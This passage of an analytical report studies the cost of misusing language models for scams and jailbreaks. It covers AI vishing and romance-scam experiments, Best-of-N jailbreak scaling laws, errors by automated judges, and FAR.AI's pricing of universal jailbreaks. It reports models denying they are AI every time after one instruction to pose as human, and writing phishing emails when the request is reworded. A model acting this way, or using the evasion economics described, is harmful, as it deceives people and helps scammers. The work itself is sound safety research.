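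The same happened with phone calls, where each conversation has to be new. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that conducts voice-phishing calls on its own, with GPT-4 Turbo generating the words and a synthetic voice speaking them. The model refused in their first pilot, so they changed its instructions. The system then made the study's 720 calls, a third of which tried to extract sensitive information.

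The 240 participants played secretaries at a made-up company and had only made-up data to disclose. Overall, 52% disclosed something sensitive, such as a password or the chief executive's private number. The share was 77% among participants who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest warnings.

A scam call cost $0.39 on average, nearly three quarters of it for the synthetic voice. Dividing by the share of people who disclosed something gives $0.50 to $1.16 per successful call. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that warnings might deter attackers by more than doubling this cost. Deterrence seems unlikely if a stolen password is worth more than a dollar or so. The warnings still protected more than half of the people who would otherwise have disclosed something.

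Bans also have no effect on an attacker who uses an open-weight model. In the trials by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3 succeeded 60% and 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4. The open-weight models' emails were somewhat worse, and fewer than 60% had a credible sender, compared with 88% of GPT-4's. Attackers can also get around a ban by using stolen or resold access to a better model.

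### Romance-baiting

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message over weeks or months and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked on these scams, most of whom had been trafficked, and five people who had lost money to them.

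The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of them only chatted with victims. They contacted strangers, asked about their jobs, families and investments, and dropped those who had little money or seemed doubtful. They built trust with the rest over weeks, following scripts and working under quotas that managers enforced with threats and violence. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to hand the conversation over to senior staff, who took the money. The remaining 13% of the division took victims' money and also handled management, money laundering and technology.

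All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, which they then copied into the chat. None described an operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building; trafficked workers were still cheaper. The insiders expected experienced people to keep handling the final stage in any case, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

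To find out whether AI could do the chatting, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%.

Of the 22 volunteers, ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may have affected the result.

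The questionnaires give firmer evidence. The volunteers reported trusting the AI significantly more than their human partners, and most of them sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. However, those partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

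In principle, this scam should be more vulnerable to refusals than any phishing email. Suppose a conversation takes 1,000 AI-written messages at one cent each, and one conversation in ten brings in $20,000. The average conversation is worth $2,000, and its text costs about $10 if the model never refuses. At a success rate of 1%, the scammer would need 100,000 tries, which would cost $1,000 and produce 99,000 refusals. Under the earlier assumptions about bans, the scammer would also lose about 990 accounts, at a cost of $79,200. Having a worker write the messages would become easier long before the success rate fell that low.

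Success rates for romance-scam messages are far above 1% because most of the messages are ordinary, such as a question about someone's day or sympathy over a bad week, and give a model no reason to refuse. The openly fraudulent part comes at the end, and the scam operation's senior staff write it themselves, so the model may never receive it.

### Requests that look innocent

AI companies train their models to admit to being AI, which could have interfered with the romance experiment. The researchers found that a single instruction to pose as a human overrode this training. They then asked three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whether they were AI, 300 times in total, and the models denied it every time.

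Commercial filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is the fairest test, because the other two look mainly for abusive language and missed every tax scam in a comparison set. Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations, and each time for something harmless rather than the scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance conversations, also mistakenly, in one case classing a friendly joke as harassment.

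Phishing emails are only slightly more conspicuous. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that most models refused open requests for phishing but wrote the same kind of email when the request didn't mention phishing. The models never refused to research the targets. The researchers note that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A recruiter might ask a chatbot for the same email about a research job, so a model couldn't refuse the scammer without also refusing the recruiter.

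An attacker may not need a jailbreak at all. A neutrally worded request for a phishing email arguably counts as one, but it requires no special method, so it takes very little effort to find and gives the developer no specific weakness to patch. Requests for the friendly messages in a romance scam don't count even under this loose definition, because safeguards aren't meant to block them.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found some evidence that models could detect more malicious requests than they do now. They collected 1,750 requests for emails that drew on a target's social media posts and imitated their style. GPT-4 complied with 82% of them. Three safety filters caught 0% to 19% of the requests in their standard form, but 84% to 96% when given a description of the attack. A classifier trained on such requests correctly sorted 98% of a test set and blocked no harmless requests.

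The harmless requests in that test came from old office emails at the energy company Enron, so they were easy to tell apart from requests to profile a stranger on Instagram. A harder test would use requests from salespeople and recruiters, who also look people up before writing to them. Until someone runs it, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how many legitimate users such a classifier would block.

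A refusal rate for scam requests therefore mostly measures how a model responds to people who reveal what they are doing. That has some value, since beginners may ask openly and give up after a refusal. But a model that refuses 95% of open requests and one that refuses 30% could be equally useful to a scammer who asks for a friendly email about free coffee. Heiding and Lermen's study included a group of requests that didn't mention crime, which is closer to what a careful scammer would send. A high refusal rate for those requests would be more impressive, but only if the model still helped people who wanted similar messages for honest reasons.

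Developers can learn more from an account's behaviour over time than from one request. A single friendly message to a stranger is unremarkable, but an account that keeps up affectionate conversations with fifty strangers and steers each of them towards cryptocurrency is easier to recognise as a scam. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* recommends looking for such patterns across whole conversations. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models. With this kind of monitoring, developers can cut off an attacker even if the model never refuses a request.

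## Best-of-N jailbreaking and the cost of repeated attempts

When a model refuses a request, the simplest thing an attacker can do is try again. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested this approach in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). Their method sends up to N slightly varied versions of a request, stopping when one gets a harmful answer. Of 159 requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when asked once in plain wording and 78% within 10,000 varied attempts at each.

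OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long since replaced the models in the study, so its success rates and prices are out of date. The study is still useful because the researchers recorded the cost at each stage.

### What the attempts cost

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% for $1.61 | 42% for $4.33 | 8% for $17 |
| 100 | 64% for $3.21 | 49% for $8.66 | 11% for $34 |
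| 500 | 81% for $16 | 66% for $43 | 23% for $171 |
| 1,000 | 85% for $32 | 74% for $87 | 30% for $343 |
| 10,000 | 95% for $321 | 89% for $866 | 50% for $3,428 |

The dollar amounts appear to cover all 159 requests together. If so, each success cost about 2 cents on GPT-4o-mini at 50 attempts and about $43 on Gemini 1.5 Pro at 10,000 attempts. Both models had a success rate of about 50%, so reporting only that rate would leave out a cost difference of more than 2,000 times.

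The amounts include the cost of an AI grader that checked the answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the grader made up 95% of the total. A real attacker also needs to find the one good answer among hundreds of refusals, but could use a cheaper grader.

Later successes cost far more than early ones. On GPT-4o, the first 50 attempts per request produced about 66 successes at no more than 7 cents each. Increasing the attempts per request from 1,000 to 10,000 produced only about 23 more successes. Those would have cost between $4 and $9 each if the attacker had stopped retrying each request once it succeeded.

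The attacker also can't reuse much. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. Each prompt also contained just one request, so the attacker has to start over for a new one. In the profit model, the expense of Best-of-N is therefore part of the cost of every usable output (a/p), not a one-off search cost (F).

Attackers can lower the cost of an attack by combining jailbreak methods. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a second kind of jailbreak cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218.

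### Two requests with the same average

The retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is correct for a single request with a fixed chance of success, but it can be very inaccurate when p is an average over many requests.

Suppose each try costs one cent, and one request has a 10% chance of success per try while another has a 0.001% chance. On average, a success takes 10 tries and costs 10 cents for the first request, and takes 100,000 tries and costs $1,000 for the second. Calculating from their average success rate of 5% would instead give 20 tries and 20 cents for both.

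| Tries per request | Easy request | Hard request | Average of the two | Prediction if both had a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The average success rate hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 tries, but an attacker with enough money would still get the hard answer eventually. A tester who looks at the average might therefore wrongly think that the attack has reached its limit.

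Real requests also differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded on 49% of 159 requests to GPT-4o within 100 attempts per request. If all the requests had been equally hard, the success rate would have reached 99.9% within 1,000 attempts, but it was 74%. Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model also tended to be hard on others.

An average success rate is therefore especially misleading when the attacker cares which request succeeds. A scammer can switch to whichever wording or story works most easily, but someone who needs the answer to one particular question about a weapon can't switch to an easier question. The success rate for the question they need answered may be thousands of times lower than the average.

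### How fast success grows

Testing a model 10,000 times on every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for a rule that predicts high numbers of attempts from low ones. Hughes and colleagues found that most of their results followed a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to each model's results. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For GPT-4o, the left-hand side fell from 0.71 at 100 attempts to 0.30 at 1,000, a factor of about 0.42. Applying that factor again predicts a success rate of 88% at 10,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 89%. Across the text models, forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts differed from the final rate by 4.4 percentage points on average.

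Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an explanation for the power law. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is then roughly

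unbroken share = C × N^(−α)

The constant α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero, and a smaller α means the success rate grows more slowly. If α is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that remain unbroken.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In this study too, the ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N did worse than another attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

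In June 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that success can grow much faster than this. When they added specially optimised text to the requests, the unbroken share on some models fell according to

unbroken share = C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The last term is exponential and eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues' explanation is that a power law requires some requests on which attacks almost never succeed. A strong attack may have some minimum chance of success on even the safest request, so repeated attempts soon succeed on all of them. If the minimum is one in a thousand, at least one of 10,000 tries will succeed more than 99.99% of the time. They saw this faster growth in a small Llama model, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack.

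Forecasts depend heavily on whether the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law or exponentially. Suppose 10% of requests are unbroken after 1,000 tries each, and each try costs one cent. Under a power law with α = 0.3, reducing that share to 1% would take about 2.2 million tries per request, or $22,000. If the share falls exponentially, it would take 2,000 tries per request, or $20.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both accounts. He attacked small open-weight models up to 10,000 times on each of 400 requests and found no fixed power law. On one model, the exponent (α in Feng and colleagues' formula) rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. The older GPT-4o results suggest a similar trend, where the share of requests still unbroken fell by 49% between 100 and 1,000 attempts and by 56% between 1,000 and 10,000.

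Biroli argues that the exponential phase can come from the size of the test set. Every test set has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the unbroken share depends only on that one, and the chance that a single request keeps failing always shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. With the two invented requests above, only the hard one is left after a few hundred tries, and the unbroken share is half of 0.99999^N. If the test set also included a request with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per try, the exponential phase would begin much later. When Biroli drew smaller groups from his 400 requests, their curves turned exponential sooner.

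This explanation fits Biroli's own data well, but it may not explain the results of Halder and colleagues, because some of their attacks optimise the added text step by step, and Biroli says his model does not describe such attacks. Repeating their experiment with a much larger set of requests would help settle this. If the exponential phase then began later, the size of the test set would be the likely cause.

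Biroli's model also implies that, for the same average difficulty, an AI system whose requests vary widely in difficulty resists very persistent attackers better, though it fails sooner on the easy requests. That could be worthwhile if the hardest requests are also the most dangerous.

### Judges that see jailbreaks where there are none

Each retry gives an automated judge another chance to mistake a failure for a jailbreak. FAR.AI's judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks. If it made such errors independently on 100 useless answers to the same request, it would have a 90% chance of counting at least one as a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues manually reviewed every answer their grader flagged to catch such errors, though they accepted answers that gave only part of the harmful information.

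Biroli had two automated judges score the same four million answers from one model. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and a stricter judge from the HarmBench test suite flagged 0.3%. He then classified 500 of the answers by hand in a blind audit and set aside 37 that he was unsure about.

| Answers flagged by | Share that the human audit found harmful |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 14% |
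| HarmBench judge | 79% |
| Both judges | 88% |

The errors were worst on the requests that matter most for forecasts. For the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 audited answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, nearly always wrongly. At that rate, a request that never truly succeeds has a 76% chance of appearing to succeed within 100 tries.

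Such errors can also create a false exponential phase, because they make every request appear to have at least some minimum chance of success. With Granite as the judge, each of the 400 requests appeared to succeed at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts, and the exponential phase began after about 100 attempts. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 39 of the requests never succeeded.

Judges also miss real jailbreaks. Of 96 audited answers that neither judge had flagged, three were harmful. If the same share held across all 3.8 million such answers, the judges would have missed more than 100,000 jailbreaks, several times the number that Granite correctly flagged. The true rate for this model could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, so Granite's 4.4% might be close to the true rate by accident, even though most of the answers it flagged were harmless.

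### Rare outputs among millions of users

A developer also has to worry about large numbers of people who each try once. It may test a few thousand queries before release, but users will send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test.

The method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted output. This probability is informative even when the output never appears in testing. The researchers then fit an extreme-value distribution to the highest probabilities. Engineers use the same kind of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

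Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular dangerous output, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of ten million queries would have a one-in-100 chance. The model could pass every test and still produce that output soon after release.

The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those people will later send. Past usage may be a good guide to ordinary users, but attackers look for queries nobody has sent before. The researchers suggest that developers could also search for such queries during testing. After release, developers could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the risk will stay low.

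### Measures that include the cost

A success rate combined with the attacker's effort is more informative than either alone. The simplest combination is the cost per success that Miah and colleagues use, which is the attacker's average effort divided by the success rate. If the effort is converted into money, this is close to the figure required for the profit model.

Miah and colleagues counted messages for some attacks and whole attempts or rewordings for others, so we can't tell from their figures which attack is cheapest. Their count per success is also an average over easy and hard requests. With a limit of 100 tries, the two invented requests would average about 110 tries per success, which is far too high for the easy one and far too low for the hard one.

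*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of computer operations each one uses. Its risk-compute curves show the share of requests that have succeeded after a given amount of computing, and it summarises each curve by the amount needed to reach 50%.

On one model with seven billion parameters, an attack using ready-made templates succeeded on 94% of requests within ten steps, and an attack that used the model's own parameters to search for effective text succeeded on 73%. The search attack needed nearly 18 times as much computing as the template attack to reach 50%. Going from a model with half a billion parameters to one with seven billion multiplied the computing needed by 20 for the search attack and by 2.8 for the template attack.

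Even the expensive attack cost little money. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run it on 200 requests. If renting the processor costs $1 an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request, compared with half a cent or less for the templates. The difference could determine whether the one-person scam, which is expected to earn five cents per message, is profitable.

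The curves leave out the attacker's labour and the risk of losing an account. They also give every kind of harm the same weight, although the computing needed varied about fivefold between kinds. On one model with extra safety training, requests about cybercrime needed the least computing and requests for harassment the most. A single curve for all requests would hide the model's weakness on cybercrime, which a criminal hacker could exploit.

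The cost-aware success rate that Menon and Cheng proposed in October 2026 is meant to reflect the risk of detection. It gives each success a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls to the model after the first and N is the maximum allowed. Failures score zero. Because K cannot exceed N, a success never loses more than 20% of its value, however many calls it took.

In one experiment, the attack always used all 20 of its calls, so its score was exactly 80% of the ordinary success rate on each of the three models. The score added no information about which model was harder to attack.

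The score also measures calls as a share of the attack's own limit, while the risk of detection depends on how many calls are made. Suppose one refusal in a hundred leads to a ban, as in the phishing example. An attacker who first succeeds on the 20th call had an 83% chance of getting that far without a ban, while one who first succeeds on the 250th had an 8% chance. The score deducts 20% from both if each has reached the limit for their attack.

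## FAR.AI's price for a reusable jailbreak

A universal jailbreak can be reused for new requests, unlike the prompts that Best-of-N jailbreaking finds. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding one, F in the profit model, for four flagship models. Their estimate was a few hundred dollars in most fields for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

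### How the test worked

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine these in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester specified the other 500 by hand.

The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each field. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half were openly harmful. Testing every combination with every request on four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers filtered the combinations in three rounds.

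| Round | Requests per field | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

The first round cost little and rarely discarded effective jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing it, while one with a true success rate of 25% has an 11% chance. Combinations that passed all three rounds in at least one field counted as universal jailbreaks.

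| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 hand-picked combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. To find a combination that worked on Grok 4.5, someone would need to try about 16 on average from the random list, compared with 1.3 from the tester's list.

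The researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model. When they sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, each of the four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model began to answer. The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the explosives requests this way, which suggests that their developers had concentrated on biology.

The judge's errors may also have concealed some biology jailbreaks. It missed a third of the real successes in biology, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% on average, below the 75% bar. At the judge's overall miss rate of 23.6%, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Both figures assume that the judge misses strong and weak answers equally often. It probably misses more of the weak ones, and it did pass ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

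### From attempts to dollars

To turn these results into a price, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and works through the combinations in random order until one proves reliable. In simplified form, the expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × adjustment for near-duplicates

The price per attempt depends on how long the request and answer are and what the developer charges for them. A candidate is one combination of building blocks.

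The number of attempts per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker tests. In the researchers' main scenario, the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors get 103 attempts in total. With that many, a candidate whose true success rate is exactly 75% has about a 5% chance of passing the statistical test, and one at 85% has an 80% chance. If s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight attempts, then

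attempts per candidate = 8 + 95s

The number of candidates an attacker must try depends on how common universal ones are. If one in 50 is universal, the attacker needs to try 50 on average. The researchers refine this by giving each candidate a probability of passing, which they lower for unreliable candidates. For example, a measured success rate of 60% counts as 47.5%, while anything above 90% counts as 100%.

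The last factor raises the price when the working jailbreaks resemble each other. If ten of them are variations on one idea, the researchers treat them as fewer than ten separate weaknesses. But the resemblance shouldn't matter to an attacker who searches in random order. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker finds the first one after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten are alike. The adjustment matters more to the developer, who might be able to block all ten with a single fix.

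For Grok 4.5 on cyber requests, the estimated cost is $206 with the eight-attempt screen and $954 if the attacker gives every candidate the full 103 attempts. Dividing $954 by 103 gives $9.26 for the other three factors combined, and dividing $206 by $9.26 gives an average of about 22 attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets the first eight attempts and only those that pass the screen get the other 95, so about 15% must have passed (8 + 95 × 0.15 ≈ 22). This assumes that the screen almost never rejects a universal jailbreak.

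If each attempt cost five cents, $9.26 would correspond to about 185 candidates, including the adjustment for near-duplicates. The attacker would make about 4,100 attempts with the screen and 19,000 without it.

Screening saves even more on a better-defended model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it cuts the price for cyber requests from $6,200 to $581. Only about 2% of candidates survived the first eight attempts, which implies an average of fewer than ten attempts per candidate.

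### Which price an attacker would pay

FAR.AI also gives a much lower price of $24 for Grok 4.5 on cyber requests. This is what the researchers spent on those requests divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This average is useful to someone who wants many jailbreaks, such as a developer collecting examples to train a classifier.

The $58 used as a search cost in the earlier examples is the same kind of average, taken across all five fields. It implies total spending of about $3,650 on 63 jailbreaks. Some of those jailbreaks were universal in only one field, and none was universal in biology, yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every field tested.

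An attacker usually wants to know the expected cost of finding one reliable jailbreak, and the $206 estimate comes closest to measuring that. The $954 estimate assumes the attacker keeps testing candidates that have already failed repeatedly, which no careful attacker would do.

Even $206 may overstate the price for an attacker with modest needs. It includes the questionable adjustment for near-duplicates, and an attacker with ten questions can try a candidate on those ten instead of running 103 tests. When Timm and colleagues varied how precisely the attacker measures the success rate, the number of confirmation attempts ranged from 21 to 441, and the price rose roughly in proportion. The models ranked in the same order every time, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

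Oddly, the price falls when the researchers demand a higher success rate, because confirming a higher rate takes fewer attempts. A cheaper jailbreak in these figures is therefore not necessarily less effective.

Bans could cost the attacker much more than the queries do. If nearly all of the 4,100 attempts ended in refusals, and each refusal cost an average of 80 cents in banned accounts, as in the phishing example, the attacker would lose about $3,300 worth of accounts while spending $206 on queries. FAR.AI's estimates leave out the cost of bans and the labour of building the software.

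### What "more than $14,200" means

The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the number of failures. Let r be the share of all possible random combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is

(1 − r)^1000

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work. If so, an attacker would need to test at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The $14,200 is the estimated cost of testing that many.

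If the researchers had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, the same method would have given a bound of about $142,000 for the same safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where the researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for them.

The bound applies to average spending, and lucky attackers would spend less. If exactly three combinations in 1,000 worked, half of all attackers would find one for less than about $9,800, and one in ten for less than $1,500.

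The price also applies only to random search with a fixed set of building blocks. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. These take more queries but can succeed where fixed attacks fail. Zhu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against the classifiers protecting three earlier Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got through. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said explicitly that the test was not the hardest possible.

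Skilled people can adapt too. The 500 hand-picked combinations also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tester had to spread them evenly across attack types and did not tailor them to any model. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found jailbreaks for every system it examined. On some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $700, a twentieth of FAR.AI's bound, though the newest models may take longer.

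By August 2026 somebody had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper say it produced help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, since the 1,500 failures show only that one kind of search is expensive.

People without FAR.AI's software could face higher costs than any of these estimates. They would have to collect the building blocks, write a program to combine them and find a way to judge thousands of answers. Most would probably try an easier model first. The high price of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 protects potential victims only if the attacker needs something that Grok 4.5 cannot provide for $206.

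### Tests of other and newer models

In *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), the security company F5 placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August list for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. These were also the best and worst of the four models FAR.AI tested.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on models released since then. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

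These rates cannot be converted into a price for a universal jailbreak. Suppose 100 attacks have an average success rate of 3%. If three of them work on every request and the others never work, an attacker would find a universal jailbreak after trying about 33 attacks and could then reuse it. If each attack instead works on a different 3% of requests, there is no universal jailbreak, and the attacker would need about 33 tries for every new answer.

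### Spreading the cost over many uses

Spread over enough usable outputs, even the higher search cost becomes small.

| Usable outputs | Share of a $206 search | Share of a $14,200 search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $206 | $14,200 |
| 100 | $2.06 | $142 |
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $1.42 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.0002 | $0.014 |

A hacker who earns $1,000 from each output recovers $206 with the first output and $14,200 after 15. The one-person scam, which earns five cents per message, would need 4,120 messages to recover $206 and 284,000 to recover $14,200, even if the attempts were free. A high search cost can therefore stop petty fraud but does little to prevent lucrative crimes.

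The developer can also reduce the number of outputs, n, by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. It then lasts h/ln 2 months on average, or about 1.44h. An attacker who obtains u usable outputs a month gets 1.44uh in total, so the search cost per output is

F/n = F / (1.44uh)

If an attacker produces 1,000 outputs a month and a jailbreak has a half-life of one month, a $206 search adds 14 cents to the cost of each output. If the developer cuts the half-life to a week, the search adds 62 cents. Halving the half-life raises this cost as much as doubling the price of finding a jailbreak, so a developer with mediocre safeguards can partly make up for them by patching quickly.

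There is little evidence on how long jailbreaks last. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 around the start of July 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Ten of its hand-picked combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, it found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A new release can therefore stop jailbreaks from being universal in one field but leave the model as vulnerable as before in the others.

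FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without changes on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded with 98–100% of requests in every field.

Poor reporting channels probably lengthen the half-life too. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, which may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

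### When to save a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker with a strong jailbreak might keep it secret until a more capable model comes out. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of this choice. If the attacker waits Δ months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−Δ/h). Meanwhile, AI capabilities double every τ months, and the value of using the jailbreak rises by one unit with each doubling. The expected value of waiting is therefore

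U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

−(ln 2)/h + 1/(τ + Δ) = 0

best delay = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only when the half-life is more than about 0.69 times the doubling time.

The article uses 4.3 months for τ, which was the research organisation METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The threshold is then a half-life of three months.

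| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 7.8 times |

The last row uses the half-life of unknown software flaws, which survive for a median of about five years before somebody discloses them, according to an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that the article cites. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably stop working sooner, because the developer can see every attempt. With a half-life of six months, waiting increases the expected value by only about 20%, which may not be worth the risk and the delay.

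The formula also treats a jailbreak as if the attacker could use it at only one moment. If using a jailbreak did not shorten its life, the attacker could use it today and again on the next model. The only reason to save it is that using it helps the developer discover it.

This can be added to the model by giving the jailbreak a half-life of h while it stays secret and a shorter half-life, k, once the attacker starts using it regularly. If the attacker collects income for as long as it works, the best delay becomes

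best delay = (h − k)/ln 2 − τ

Suppose a jailbreak kept secret has a half-life of six months. If regular use cuts that to one month, the best delay before starting to use it falls from 4.4 months to 2.9. If use cuts it only to three months, the attacker should start immediately. The faster jailbreaks are detected and patched once in use, the more reason attackers have to save them rather than use them now.

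The results also depend on how value grows with capabilities. If value doubled each time capabilities doubled, instead of rising by one unit, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than τ would do best to wait indefinitely. If value did not grow at all, the attacker would gain nothing by waiting. Phishing is close to this case, because current models already write convincing emails. Cyberattacks may be closer to the first case, since a stronger model might break into systems that today's models cannot.

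The article's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. If they are, tests based on public techniques will underestimate what happens when a much more capable model is released, because its safeguards will face attacks that nobody has used before and that the developer has had no chance to learn from.

### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

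FAR.AI's judge checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

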